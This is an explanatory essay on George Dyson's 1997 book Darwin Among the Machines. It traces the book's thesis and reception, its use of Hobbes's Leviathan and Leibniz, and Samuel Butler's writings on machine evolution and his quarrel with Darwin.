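# George Dyson's Darwin Among the Machines (1997) and the History of Ideas about Machine Evolution

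## What is Darwin Among the Machines, and what does it argue?

*Darwin Among the Machines: The Evolution of Global Intelligence* is a 1997 book by George Dyson, an American historian of technology. It tells the history of computing and telecommunications from the seventeenth century to the early World Wide Web. Dyson interprets this history as a case of machine evolution, in which machines or programs change over generations by variation, inheritance and selection, as living things do. The title comes from an 1863 newspaper letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, who was then farming sheep in New Zealand. Dyson treats Butler, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes and several twentieth-century mathematicians as a lineage, or one developing line of thought, whether or not each knew the work of the one before.

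Writers on AI risk argue that advanced AI could escape human control or destroy humanity. They look for precursors because an old warning is harder to dismiss as a passing fashion, and sometimes because the dates astonish them. For example, in *The Book of Machines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer marvels that Butler published on machine evolution within fifteen years of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

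### The author

Dyson (born 1953) grew up at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, New Jersey. His father was the physicist Freeman Dyson, who helped develop quantum electrodynamics, and his mother was the logician Verena Huber-Dyson. Both had come to the Institute as young researchers in 1948. In the Institute's *Oral History Project Interview Transcript* (2010), Dyson remembers living in the woods and not being allowed in most of the buildings. Von Neumann's machine, one of the first modern computers, stood in a plain brick building down the hill from the family's house.

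Dyson never finished high school. At sixteen or seventeen he left for British Columbia, where he crewed cargo ships and lived in a tree house for three years, according to Tromp Hoover's *We live in the future* (2012). He built kayaks based on Aleut designs and wrote his first book, *Baidarka* (1986), about them. It came out after well over twenty publishers had turned it down.

Dyson researched *Darwin Among the Machines* without leaving Bellingham, Washington. In a message to a mailing list, Dyson (1997), in *re george Dyson*, credited a small university library, interlibrary loan and a collection of recorded interviews with computer pioneers. Paul Baran, who appears in the book, is an engineer who devised packet switching (cutting messages into small blocks that travel separately through a network, as on the internet). In a letter to the publisher, which his colleague Ware (1997) circulated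 in *DARWIN AMONG THE MACHINES*, Baran wrote that Dyson had got things exactly right on every matter Baran knew at first hand. That is good evidence for the chapters on recent computing, but not for what the book says about Hobbes or Butler.

### Editions and structure

Addison-Wesley published *Darwin Among the Machines* in the United States in 1997, and Allen Lane published the British hardback in February 1998. Basic Books reissued it in September 2012. The text of the reissue is almost certainly that of 1997, although booksellers list it as a second edition. The twelve chapter titles are the same and in the same order as in 1998, the listed page count is still 304, and Basic Books describes it in its catalogue only as "a new paperback edition", with no mention of a new chapter or preface.

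The subtitle was a compromise. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, a talk at Wake Forest University, Dyson (2000) recalled that the publisher wanted "The Future of Global Intelligence" and that he refused because he had written a history. He added that even the final subtitle was backwards, and that the real subject is "the global intelligence of evolution".

Most of the chapters borrow their titles from earlier works. "Leviathan" is Hobbes's treatise of 1651, "On Computable Numbers" is Turing's paper of 1936, and "Theory of Games and Economic Behavior" is the 1944 book by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. "On Distributed Communications" is Baran's series of reports on packet switching. "There's Plenty of Room at the Top" changes "Bottom" to "Top" in the title of a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman on very small machines. The eleventh chapter is named after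 Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), a novel about the far future of humanity, and the last after a memoir by Dyson's grandfather, the composer Sir George Dyson. A typical chapter tells the history around its title, with long quotations, and ends with about a page of Dyson's own reflections on life and intelligence.

The cast is large. Dyson once counted 86 mathematicians in the index. Five people carry most of the story:

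- Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), the English philosopher, held that reasoning is computation and described a society as an artificial creature with people for its parts.
- Samuel Butler (1835–1902), later a well-known novelist and a persistent critic of Darwin, applied the theory of evolution to machines in the 1863 letter.
- Alan Turing (1912–1954), the English mathematician, described a universal machine, which can carry out any computation if it has the right instructions.
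- John von Neumann (1903–1957), the Hungarian-American mathematician, led the project that built the Institute's computer.
- Nils Barricelli (1912–1993), a Norwegian-Italian mathematician, used that computer in 1953 to see whether patterns of numbers could evolve.

### The thesis

Dyson scatters his argument across the ends of the chapters and never sets it out in order. The steps below are reconstructed from passages that he and his reviewers reproduced.

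Dyson's argument begins with a definition of intelligence. In a passage quoted by Sasaki (2009), he says that intelligence depends on the ability to select, whether that means picking a signal out of noise or a strategy that leads to a reward. This kind of selection can build up in small steps. In Dyson's account, Darwin therefore kept intelligence in nature but replaced a God who chose all the creatures at once with the "lesser intelligence" of a universe that chose them step by step.

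The second step in Dyson's argument is that "All intelligence is collective", a line Andrew Leonard highlighted in Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?* (1997). A group or network has collective intelligence when it can solve problems that none of its parts could solve alone. The human brain is the standard example, since no single neuron understands anything. Dyson applies this to the molecules in a cell and the processors in a network, and says that in each case the intelligence comes from accumulated small mistakes rather than a master plan.

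If that is right, evolution itself qualifies as intelligent. Dyson draws on Barricelli for this argument, which appears most fully in the excerpts that Dyson (1997) published as *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life*. A species contains many individuals with different combinations of genes, so it tests many combinations in parallel, and sexual reproduction recombines those that have already worked. This finds good solutions much faster than blind trial and error would, and "efficient search is what intelligence is all about". One objection is that an unfit animal needs no intelligence to die. Barricelli replied that a neuron needs none to do its job either, and nobody concludes from this that people lack intelligence.

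Dyson then applies symbiogenesis, the theory that complex organisms arose when simpler ones merged permanently, to software. Machine instructions combined into subroutines, and subroutines into languages and operating systems. Code that people found useful spread to more machines, and machines that could run the popular code outsold the rest. Software grew quickly. IBM's model 650 shipped in 1954 with 6,000 lines of code. The first release of IBM's OS/360 operating system in 1966 had just under 400,000 instructions, and by the early 1970s the system had 2 million.

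Dyson himself raises the obvious objection that people design software and programs do not reproduce on their own. He replies that a program is the counterpart of a strand of DNA, not a whole organism. DNA cannot copy itself without a cell around it, so the dependence of programs on people and computers makes the likeness closer. This is a good reply about copying but a much weaker one about design, because programmers change code with a purpose and the mutations of standard Darwinism have none. Dyson's sympathy for Butler, who doubted that variation in nature is blind, softens this contrast, but most biologists would keep it.

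The last step in Dyson's argument is the network. In the Wake Forest talk he argued that body size and the speed of nerves have limited how large a living thing can grow, but that the laws of physics allow something larger once signals travel by radio and optical fibre. He expected this larger thing to include people. He told Salon that the Net would stop within a minute without the people at their desks, and he wrote of human beings and microprocessors merging into one "complex collective organism". In his account, nobody designs this organism, and its members need not understand it, any more than a neuron understands the brain. Cohen (1998), in *Darwin Among the Machines*, quotes Dyson's warning that when such an intelligence speaks, it may not use a language we can follow.

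Dyson leaves open whether this is good news. He told Salon that multicellular life was "the end of freedom" for single cells, and that human beings are now at a similar stage. He put more stress on the danger that human intelligence would wither from disuse. He repeated this warning in 2000, and in a recent profile, the National Academies' *George Dyson*, his main concern is still that people will hand over their judgement to AI systems that work well.

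### What reviewers made of it

The most useful review is *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines* by Peter Suber, a philosopher at Earlham College in Indiana. He calls the book "an argument disguised as an intellectual history". He knew of no other history of pre-twentieth-century thinking about machine intelligence that was as rich or surprising, and he liked that Dyson focused on people and machines evolving together rather than on the stand-alone robot mind. His one complaint concerns the thesis, because he found the reflections at the ends of the chapters brief, sometimes oracular, and only loosely connected to the evidence before them. He was willing to believe that nobody could yet argue the thesis in the detail that philosophers expect, but he still wanted Dyson to try.

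Others had trouble finding the thesis at all. Mateosian (1997), in *Darwin among the Machines*, a review for the engineering magazine *IEEE Micro*, doubted that the book had an identifiable one and offered Dyson's remark that nature is on the side of the machines as its central idea. A blogger who had read the book in 1998 wrote in *Global Intelligence* (2008) that they had never been quite sure what Dyson was trying to do. Mateosian reports that Dyson makes no predictions, while Cohen takes Dyson's main claim to be that a conscious mind will inevitably evolve from present technology. Both were careful and friendly readers, so their opposite accounts support Suber's view.

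The biologist Lynn Margulis had no such difficulty. In *Perfection in grenade throwing* (Times Higher Education, 1998), she sides with Butler and Dyson against Darwin, arguing that organisms take an active part in their own evolution, and she accepts that living things and machines evolve together. Her approval carries some weight because she knew the biology far better than Dyson did. But she also had a stake in the argument, since she had spent much of her career arguing that complex cells arose by symbiosis, and Dyson credits her with making that view respectable again.

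In a hostile 1998 notice, The Independent's *Hypewatch* column called the book "technological history with a mystical spin" and objected that Dyson turns a history of politics and money into a force of nature. The column unfairly treats him as a simple optimist; he told Salon that "protoplasmic forms of life ought to feel threatened". Its objection about money is better. In 2000 Dyson said that successful code now acquires money in order to survive, which includes investors in the evolutionary story but makes it easy to forget that they could have decided otherwise.

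The book partly meets Suber's complaint. It supports the claim that evolution is a kind of intelligence with a mechanism, a set of experiments and a reply to an objection, so "important if true" (a phrase Suber borrows from a colleague's comments on student papers) is too harsh a verdict on that claim. The claim about software is only half argued, and the claim about a global mind is barely argued. The trouble with the last claim goes back to the definition of intelligence at the start. If intelligence means efficient selection, then a network of people and computers plainly has some, but so does a market or an ant colony, and the claim is less startling than the subtitle promises. If it means a mind with thoughts of its own, which is how Cohen read it, then nothing in the earlier steps shows that connecting more parts will produce one. Leonard, who admired the book, also said it is never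 clear how routers and torrents of data add up to a new intelligent species. Dyson more or less conceded this to him, saying "You can only sort of hint at things" and "you have to rely a great deal on analogies."

Dyson kept this habit in his later book *Analogia*. Chivers, who reviewed it in *The Spectator*, enjoyed the separate histories but kept waiting for Dyson to connect them, which he never did.

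## Why does the book begin with Thomas Hobbes?

Dyson opens with Hobbes because the rest of the book depends on two claims that Hobbes made in English two centuries before Butler: that a machine can in some sense be alive, and that thinking is a kind of arithmetic. In the Wake Forest talk, Dyson called him the "opening character" in a "collection of heretics", people whose ideas were believed only later. Hobbes did hold both views, but he wrote them down while arguing for why people should obey a government. He wrote most of *Leviathan* (1651) in Paris, where he had fled as England slid towards civil war, and the war influences the argument throughout.

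### The artificial man

In a few lines at the start of the *Introduction* to *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that life is just a motion of limbs that begins in some main part inside the body. He then asks why we should not say that all automata, his word for engines that move themselves by springs and wheels as a watch does, have "an artificiall life". The heart, he adds, is only a spring, the nerves are strings and the joints are wheels.

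Hobbes continues that human skill can go beyond making watches and imitate a human being. He describes the state, or commonwealth, as an "Artificiall Man", bigger and stronger than a natural one, which people build for their own protection. In his comparison, sovereignty is the soul, since it sets the whole body moving. Officials are the joints, and reward and punishment are the nerves that pull on them. Advisers are the memory, laws are the reason and will, sedition is sickness, and civil war is death. The engraved title page shows a crowned giant rising over a landscape, his body made up of hundreds of tiny people facing his head.

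Bhorat, in a conference paper on Hobbes and automata, counts only this one mention of them in the whole of *Leviathan*. Bhorat thinks political theorists have neglected it, and argues that Hobbes's state is itself an automated device for working on people's wills. Even on this reading, Hobbes uses the automaton to explain the state. Hobbes's introduction then outlines the book, which covers the people who make up a commonwealth, the agreements that found it, the rights of its ruler and the place of religion in it.

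Dyson said in 2000 that Hobbes was the first writer in English he could find who raised the idea of artificial life. Hobbes's version of the idea was radical because it included the human mind. Tim Taylor explains in *Animals and Machines*, a chapter on the early history of self-reproducing machines, that the French philosopher René Descartes had already called animals machines but made an exception for the human mind. In a reply to Descartes that Dyson quotes, Hobbes says that the mind is only motion in some parts of a living body. If so, some other arrangement of matter could in principle have a mind, and this is the best reason for beginning the book with Hobbes.

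### Reasoning as reckoning

In chapter 5 of *Leviathan*, *Of Reason, and Science*, Hobbes defines reason as "nothing but Reckoning", by which he means adding and subtracting. These two operations are enough because multiplication is repeated addition and division is repeated subtraction. Outside mathematics, people mostly add words. Two names make a statement, two statements make a syllogism (an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises), and a string of syllogisms makes a proof. Lawyers add laws to facts to find out whether somebody did wrong.

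The fuller account is in *De Corpore* ("On Body"), a Latin treatise of 1655 that came out in English a year later. The translation is in the first volume of the Victorian edition, *The English Works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury*. In it, Hobbes gives an example of reckoning without words. Someone sees a dim shape far off and has the idea of a body. When the shape comes nearer and moves about, the observer adds the idea of something animated. When the observer hears a voice, they add the idea of something rational, and the three ideas add up to the idea of a man. As the man walks away, the observer subtracts the ideas in reverse order until none is left.

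This is recognisably an ancestor of the view that thinking consists of operations on symbols, which AI researchers in the 1950s set out to implement in machines. But Hobbes describes what gets added and never how matter does the adding. Husbands, in *Machine Intelligence*, a short history of British work in the field, credits him with helping to create the field's intellectual climate but calls his account of possible mechanisms "very sketchy". In chapter 5, Hobbes also limits reason to creatures that can speak. Children lack it until they learn to speak, and it works only when people have agreed on names and settled their definitions. Hobbes doesn't mention a calculating machine in either chapter.

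Both chapters mention public disorder. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes points out that even the ablest reasoner can get a sum wrong, and that a sum is not right just because many people approve it. When two people dispute an account, they must either accept the decision of a judge or come to blows. Hobbes justifies the state on the same grounds, that people must appoint a judge because nature does not provide one. In *De Corpore* he says that moral and political philosophy is useful because not knowing it leads to disasters, above all civil war.

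Dyson leaves out most of this and adds claims that Hobbes did not make. In the 2000 talk he said that Hobbes had shown how to build up all the processes of thought from "binary arithmetic", just as a laptop does by adding ones and zeros. Hobbes has two operations, not two digits, and he says nothing about binary numbers. The slip is forgivable in a talk, but Dyson made much the same leap in print. His 2009 essay for Make, *Retrospect — Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, refers to "the era of digital computation that Hobbes predicted". Hobbes made no prediction about machines and was describing what people already do when they think.

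### From the state to the network

Hobbes's list of the artificial man's parts includes officials, advisers, wealth and laws, but no machines. Dyson adds machines, which lets him extend the comparison to the internet. In the Make essay, the commonwealth gets its substance from its institutions and "the ingenuity of its machines". He seems to have read Hobbes this way from the beginning, since Mateosian summarised the 1997 book in the same terms, with organs giving rise to a person, and people, institutions and machines together giving rise to a higher-order group intelligence. If machines are among the parts, a society connected by wires has something like real nerves, and Hobbes's comparison starts to look like a literal description. The literary agent John Brockman, introducing Dyson's excerpts in 1997, wrote that Dyson saw the Web as a "globally networked, electronic, sentient being".

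Dyson also changes the giant's main strength from power to intelligence. He wrote in 2009 that *Leviathan* suggested an artificial intelligence that would fill the gap between the intelligence of God and that of human beings. The closest passage in Hobbes is in chapter 17, where he calls the state a "Mortall God" that protects us under the immortal one. Hobbes therefore ranks the state between God and human beings, but by its power. The sovereign frightens everyone enough to keep the peace, and Hobbes never suggests that the state knows more than its members do or solves problems that they cannot.

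Chapter 17 of *Leviathan* comes close to contradicting Dyson's view that collective intelligence needs nobody in charge. Hobbes argues that when everyone in a crowd follows their own judgement, they get in each other's way until their combined strength comes to nothing. His remedy is for all of them to hand over the right to govern themselves to one man or one assembly, so that there is a single will.

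Hobbes also explains why people need a ruler when bees and ants live together without one, each following its own appetites. He gives six reasons, among them that ants do not compete for honour, that bees do not think themselves wiser than whoever runs the hive, and that neither has speech, which lets people make good look evil and evil look good. The last reason is that these creatures agree by nature, while people agree "by Covenant only, which is Artificiall". Hobbes brings up ants to show that people are not like them, but an ant colony is a much better model for Dyson's network than the Leviathan is.

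Hobbes was further from an evolutionary view than Mateosian allowed. Mateosian thought he lacked only the mechanism of evolution for a coherent modern position, and that Dyson turned to Butler to supply it. But in Hobbes's account, people found the state deliberately, by agreement, and he compares their covenants to God's words "Let us make man." Darwin's theory replaced this kind of single, intended act of making. Hobbes's automata also have no way to evolve, since they cannot breed. His example of artificial life was a watch, and Taylor quotes the French writer Bernard de Fontenelle making the same point about watches in 1683. Fontenelle wrote that a male and a female dog-machine put together will eventually produce a third little machine, but two watches can lie side by side all their lives without producing another.

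Chapter 17 of *Leviathan* contains material that would have suited Dyson better. Hobbes describes small families that lived by robbing one another, and says that cities and kingdoms, which are only bigger families, now do the same, subduing or weakening their neighbours out of fear. He also allows that a state can form by conquest as well as by agreement. Social bodies that compete and absorb each other are at least part of an evolutionary story. But Hobbes does not describe these bodies as varying or passing on traits, and his purpose is to show why people need a strong protector.

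The link to Darwin that Dyson offered in 2000 is weaker than this. It rests on Alexander Ross, a clergyman who attacked Hobbes in a pamphlet called *Leviathan Drawn Out with a Hook* and accused him of believing that a wind, not the Holy Spirit, moved upon the waters at the creation. Dyson thinks the quarrel prepared the way for Darwin by making creation a subject that science could deal with. But the dispute was about how to read a verse of Genesis, and in *De Corpore* Hobbes expressly excludes the doctrine of God from philosophy. Dyson also exaggerates the danger to Hobbes when he says that the philosopher came very close to burning at the stake. The House of Commons named *Leviathan* in 1666 while considering a bill against atheism, and Charles II protected his old tutor, but the bill never became law and no court tried Hobbes.

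### Who had already claimed Hobbes for AI

The philosopher John Haugeland described Hobbes as an ancestor of AI before Dyson did. His essay "Semantic Engines" (1981) opens with the reckoning passage and calls it the earliest expression of the computational view of thought. His book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985) names Hobbes the "Grandfather of AI". Readers of the philosophy of AI would therefore have already known this view of Hobbes by 1997.

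Haugeland was interested in chapter 5 of *Leviathan* and in what goes on inside one head. He traced a line from Hobbes's names to computer programs that manipulate symbols. Dyson adds the giant from *Leviathan*'s introduction. He treats the state as a living body and its members' reasoning as computation, and so arrives at a society that computes, which neither Hobbes nor Haugeland had proposed. This combination makes Dyson's first chapter original, but it is also the part with the least support in Hobbes, who connects the two ideas differently. Hobbes argues that people reckon badly and disagree, so they need a sovereign to settle the matter.

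It is hard to say how far Dyson's reading has spread. Husbands, who lists the book as further reading, also finds both artificial intelligence and artificial life in Hobbes, but any reader could find artificial life on the first page of *Leviathan* without Dyson.

### Leibniz, Hooke and Erasmus Darwin

Other early figures in the book make up for what Hobbes lacks. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), whom Husbands counts among those Hobbes influenced, provides a mechanism. He worked out arithmetic using only the digits 0 and 1, and in a note of 1679 he sketched a machine to do it. A box has a row of holes, open for each 1 and shut for each 0, and marbles drop through the open holes into tracks below. He never built it. Dyson told his Wake Forest audience that running marbles downhill is the same in principle as running electrons through a voltage gradient, and that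 one could make a modern computer out of marbles, though it would be the size of New Jersey. Leibniz's design is far better evidence that matter can add than anything in Hobbes, because one can see how it would work.

In communication, Dyson draws a line from the English experimenter Robert Hooke (1635–1703) to Baran's packet switching. Hooke designed a scheme for sending messages over long distances with arrays of lanterns. According to Mateosian, it had a five-bit character code, which allows 32 combinations, enough for an alphabet. It also had encryption and control codes, which are signals that manage the exchange and carry no part of the message. The coding is closely similar to Baran's, but Hooke had no way for stations to hold a message and pass it on later, which came with the telegraph. His scheme also lacked the distributed control that lets Baran's network survive the loss of some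 of its parts.

Erasmus Darwin (1731–1802), a physician, poet and the grandfather of Charles, described life as arising gradually, in contrast to Hobbes's creation by decree. In *Zoonomia* (1794–96) he suggested that all warm-blooded animals descend from one "living filament", which improved by its own activity and passed the improvements on to its offspring. Mateosian says that Erasmus had the key ideas of his grandson's theory but never combined them into a coherent whole, and that his reputation suffered from his association with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the French naturalist who believed that animals inherit traits their parents acquired in life. Butler, who had doubts about blind variation, preferred Erasmus's version.

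## What did Samuel Butler say about machines, and what does Dyson make of it?

In the early 1860s Butler was one of Charles Darwin's keenest supporters and scorned people who credited the theory to Charles's grandfather Erasmus. He came to favor Erasmus only in the late 1870s. He had sailed for New Zealand in 1859, as *On the Origin of Species* was coming out. By his own account in *Unconscious Memory* (1880), he read it a year or two later, while living eighteen miles from the nearest house and three days' ride from a bookshop. In December 1862 he published a dialogue about it in The Press, the Christchurch newspaper. One friend explains natural selection to another with local examples, such as the settlers' cats, which have multiplied by eating the quail. Once the easy food runs out, he says, famine will kill the slower cats and spare the cunning ones, much as a farmer culls a flock. A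 copy reached Darwin, who did not know who had written it. He sent it to an English editor and praised its "clear and accurate" view of his theory.

The dialogue and the 1863 letter both appear in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a posthumous collection of his newspaper writing. The dialogue started a quarrel in The Press that ran for months, with Butler defending Darwin under the initials A. M. The letter about machines came out on 13 June 1863, near the end of the quarrel, and Butler signed it as Cellarius. Nine days later, writing as A. M. again, he worried that readers would be "dead sick of Darwin".

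### The 1863 letter

Butler begins by comparing how fast machines and living things have developed. He says that machines have advanced from the lever, which he takes as their common ancestor, to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, while animals and plants have developed far more slowly. He concludes that a new kingdom of nature has appeared. Vegetables developed from minerals, animals came after vegetables, and now there is "mechanical life", of which people have so far seen only the earliest forms.

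Butler next says that somebody better educated than himself ought to sort machines into genera and species and trace their descent. He suggests that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. This is the best idea in the letter because it gives machine evolution a cause. People keep and copy the machines that serve them and drop the rest, so machines can evolve without wanting anything.

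Butler offers two pieces of evidence, both half comic. The first is that watches descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, which shows that machines can shrink as they advance. He adds that watches may one day drive clocks to extinction, "like the earlier saurians". The second, in a footnote, is his tobacco pipe. Early pipes had a broad base under the bowl so that a smoker could rest the hot pipe on a table. By Butler's time only a useless bump remained, which he compares to the rudimentary organs of animals.

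Butler then asks what sort of creature will succeed human beings as masters of the earth, and answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He says that every day people give machines more power to regulate themselves and act on their own, and that this power will be to machines what intellect has been to us. He predicts that in time we will be the inferior race, in self-control as well as in strength, because machines feel no jealousy, greed or guilt.

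Human beings will then be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler thinks this might be quite pleasant. We treat our animals well on the whole because we need them, he argues, and the machines will need us to feed them, repair them, bury their dead and deliver their young. They also cannot eat us. If every animal in Great Britain died and foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be terrible, and the machines would be at least as badly off if people died out.

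This dependence lasts only until machines can breed for themselves. Butler points out that machines already make other machines, and he says nothing would please people more than "a fertile union between two steam engines". But he thinks such breeding is very remote.

Butler argues that more people spend their lives tending or improving machines every day, and that machine supremacy is only a matter of time. He therefore calls for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. To anyone who objects that this is impossible, he answers that we must already be slaves.

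This argument has a gap, since Butler has just explained that we will probably be better off as pets. To justify smashing every machine, he needs the premise that even comfortable captivity is intolerable, and he only hints at it with words like "bondage". His answer to the objection is also a trick, because it counts as proof of his case whether or not people can destroy the machines.

### From rivals to limbs to parasites

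Butler soon changed his mind. On 1 July 1865, after his return to England, a London paper called the Reasoner printed an enlarged version of the letter. On 29 July The Press printed *Lucubratio Ebria* (roughly, "drunken night-thoughts"), in which Butler rejects the letter's whole approach. He calls it a mistake to "animalise" machines and expect them to triumph over mankind, and blames this view on "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was himself. Mail from England took two months or more, so he must have written the rebuttal before the enlarged letter appeared in London. In 1880, having lost his only copy, he recalled that his second article came out a few days or weeks after the first, but the gap was two years.

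In the new version, Butler treats machines as parts of the human body. The limbs of animals changed by chance over millions of years, without the animals intending it. Then an ape picked up a stick, used it to learn to walk upright and to beat its younger brothers, and discovered that a creature could add limbs to itself on purpose. Human beings became what Butler calls a "vertebrate machinate mammal". The bee has a high civilisation but hardly changes, because it has no real hands and so never learned to add limbs. For Butler, an Englishman's umbrella is one of his organs, his pocket-book holds his memory, and the railway train is a giant foot he shares with five hundred others.

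Butler draws an uncomfortable conclusion from his joke that machines are limbs. A rich man has more limbs than a poor man and is therefore a more highly organised creature, which makes the Rothschilds, the banking family, "the most astonishing organisms" yet seen. On this view nobody has to fear a mechanical successor, and the trouble, if there is any, is that some people own far more limbs than others.

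*Erewhon* (1872), the novel that Turing would later mention, contains both views. The narrator finds a remote country whose people once had advanced machinery but destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years, a figure they reached through a series of compromises. He translates the treatise that persuaded them, "The Book of the Machines". Its fictional author argues that people should not feel safe just because machines have little consciousness now. A mollusc has little too, and other animals have since developed much more.

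Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of early writing about evolving machines, picks out two further arguments in the treatise. One concerns reproduction. In 1863 Butler was still waiting for machines to grow reproductive organs. The Erewhonian says that they already have a reproductive system, since other machines make nearly all of them. No single engine produces another like itself, but some plants cannot breed without bees, and in an ant colony only certain members breed. A complicated machine, he says, is like "a city or society", and machines reproduce as a society does, through many specialised members. This is a better answer than the fertile steam engines, and much closer than Hobbes's giant to the collective organism that Dyson describes.

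The other argument is that machines are parasites. They have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". Better machines bring profit, and that is enough for people to put enormous labour into making machines breed better. Meanwhile, machines may make the strong and the weak so nearly equal that selection no longer keeps human bodies fit, and the body wastes away like the bump on the pipe.

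Taylor and Dorin treat these as Butler's own fears and think he had grown more pessimistic since 1865. This is doubtful, because the words belong to a character, and another Erewhonian answers him with the argument about limbs. In *Unconscious Memory* Butler says that in 1870 and 1871, when he was writing the novel, he thought machines were best seen as limbs. He gave that view only a couple of pages because he no longer had the article, and because "there was more amusement in the other view". If so, he set out the alarming view most fully at a time when he didn't hold it.

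### Was Butler joking?

Some reviewers of *Erewhon* took the machine chapters as an attempt to make Darwin's theory look absurd. Butler denied this in the *Preface to Second Edition*, which Standard Ebooks reprints, saying that few things would be more distasteful to him than laughing at Darwin. He admits that he expected the misunderstanding but says he left the chapters unexplained because an explanation would have weakened them. He hints that they target a different book, calling them an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and saying he is surprised that no reviewer has thought of the book at which such an example would most naturally be aimed.

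Samuel Butler told Darwin privately that the machine chapters were aimed at *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Joseph Butler, an unrelated bishop, defended Christianity by arguing that its difficulties are like those we already accept in nature. On this account, the chapters are meant to show readers that a clever enough use of analogy can make a ridiculous conclusion look sound. That would be awkward for admirers of the chapters, including Dyson, who told Salon that he had to rely a great deal on analogies.

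In *Unconscious Memory*, Butler gives a different account of how he came to write the 1863 letter, and this account matters most for Dyson. After reading Darwin, he wondered where the first living germs had come from and whether life might be only a very intricate mechanism. He reasoned that a kitten thinks a shoelace is alive because it cannot see what moves it. A cat knows better, but a clockwork mouse will fool the cat. A toy mouse that could stop and start, seem to eat, and clean its face with its paws would fool us for a while. A machine with a suitable response to every emergency of life would fool us permanently, and perhaps being alive is no more than that. Perhaps a man is a kind of toy mouse that runs for seventy or eighty years. But if a complicated enough machine counts as living, engines might become complicated enough too, and people were certainly doing their best to make them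 so. Butler says this reasoning led him to the inference about machines that became the letter.

Neither account is quite neutral. In 1872 Butler had just published a book that seemed to mock a man he admired and hoped to please. In 1880 he was trying to show that he had reached his theory of heredity independently of the German physiologist Ewald Hering, who had published much the same theory earlier, so it suited him to describe his thinking as a tidy series of steps. Still, both accounts can be true, because Butler could have taken the idea seriously and seen that the argument he built on it was bad. In 1880 he also said that there was "plenty of amusement" to be had from the machine idea but that he would have to leave it sooner or later, and he judged the letter "certainly not good".

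Butler seems to have enjoyed writing the letter. He borrows a list of human miseries from Hamlet's best-known speech to show what the machines will be spared. He says that eating meat has made animals happier, and he ends by offering his field of research to the Philosophical Society free of charge. By contrast, he took a good deal of trouble over the article he wrote as if drunk. In a covering note quoted at Darwin Online, he says that he wrote hardly a sentence of it without deliberation, and "upon tea, not upon whiskey".

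In none of this does Butler say that he ever wanted anyone to destroy a machine.

### The quarrel with Darwin

Butler's break with Darwin grew out of his thinking about machines. In 1865 he had described machines as limbs. After finishing *Erewhon* and the book after it, he reversed the idea and suggested that limbs might be machines, in which case somebody must have made them. This had made him uneasy in the 1860s, because machines have designers, and he had put the question off. Now he answered that living things had made their own limbs.

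The rest of his theory comes from trying to make that answer work. He had to explain how a creature could make its own eyes without knowing how, and his explanation was habit. *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy* (Allen, 2023) explains this with Butler's example of a pianist who plays a difficult fugue while holding a conversation. Each note needs some attention, but the pianist has practised so much that the attention has become unconscious. A chick in the egg seems to have the same kind of skill, though it has had no time to practise. Butler concluded that heredity is memory, and that the chick remembers its ancestors' practice because parent and offspring are in a sense one person. An old man counts as the same person as the baby he once was, and that baby was once part of its mother. By this reasoning everybody alive is still the first cell, "with the latest additions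 and corrections". Butler found the step about personal identity in an essay that the same Bishop Butler had published as an appendix to the *Analogy*.

Butler expected this theory, which he published in *Life and Habit* (1878), to please Darwin. But while finishing the book he read the biologist St George Mivart, a critic of natural selection, and saw that he and Darwin disagreed about where variations come from. Darwin thought that offspring differ from their parents mostly by accident, and that selection keeps the useful accidents. Butler thought the accidents of one generation would cancel out those of the last, and said that natural selection would lead to stagnation unless something gave variation a steady direction. This was a fair worry in the 1870s, when most people thought that offspring blended their parents' traits, so that a useful novelty would fade within a few generations.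 Biologists later answered it by showing that genes are passed on whole.

Butler followed Lamarck, who held that when an animal's surroundings change, its desires change, then its actions, and over a long time its organs, and that its offspring inherit the result. Lamarck could not explain this inheritance, and Butler proposed that it was a form of memory. According to an editor's note, Butler's two main points in *Luck or Cunning?* (1887) were that heredity is a form of memory and that design plays a part in the development of living things. In the title, "luck" refers to Darwin's accidental variation and "cunning" to the creatures' own efforts, by which Butler thought they directed their evolution.

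Butler's dispute with Darwin was also personal. In *Evolution, Old and New* (1879) he argued that Darwin had failed to credit Erasmus Darwin, Lamarck and the French naturalist Buffon. The same year Darwin published an English translation of a German article about Erasmus. The translation contained passages that were not in the original, including a gibe at people trying to revive Erasmus's ideas, which Butler took to be aimed at him. He marked up copies of the German and English versions and gave them to the British Museum so that anybody could check.

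August Weismann, a German biologist, argued in the 1880s that an embryo sets aside its future egg or sperm cells very early, so nothing the body learns later can affect them. Butler replied that Weismann himself allowed for a slight influence, and that slight effects can add up. Few biologists since have thought they add up to much. Allen, who admires Butler, points out that the geneticist William Bateson called Butler the most brilliant of Darwin's opponents, though Bateson apparently did not believe that offspring inherit what their parents acquire. But Darwin's son Francis paid tribute to Butler in a 1908 address to the British Association, and treated inherited memory as a cause of the variation that natural selection works on.

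### Which Butler does Dyson use?

Dyson takes his title from the young Butler, who defended Darwin in The Press, but most of his ideas from the older Butler, who attacked Darwin. In her review for Times Higher Education, Margulis says that Dyson builds his story around the unresolved debate between Butler and Darwin and agrees far more with Butler. The excerpts Dyson published in 1997 open with Butler's 1880 passage about life as an intricate mechanism and do not quote the 1863 letter.

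Butler wrote that the first life must have grown out of the material substances and forces of the world, and Dyson also extends this sentence to say that life might be growing again out of the substances and forces of machines. He leaves out that Butler, a page or so later, describes dropping the idea of living machines. But Butler's final opinion in 1880 suits Dyson even better than the one he quotes. By then Butler thought that the line between living and non-living matter is arbitrary and that every molecule has a little life and consciousness in it, which makes it easy to accept that a network could be alive.

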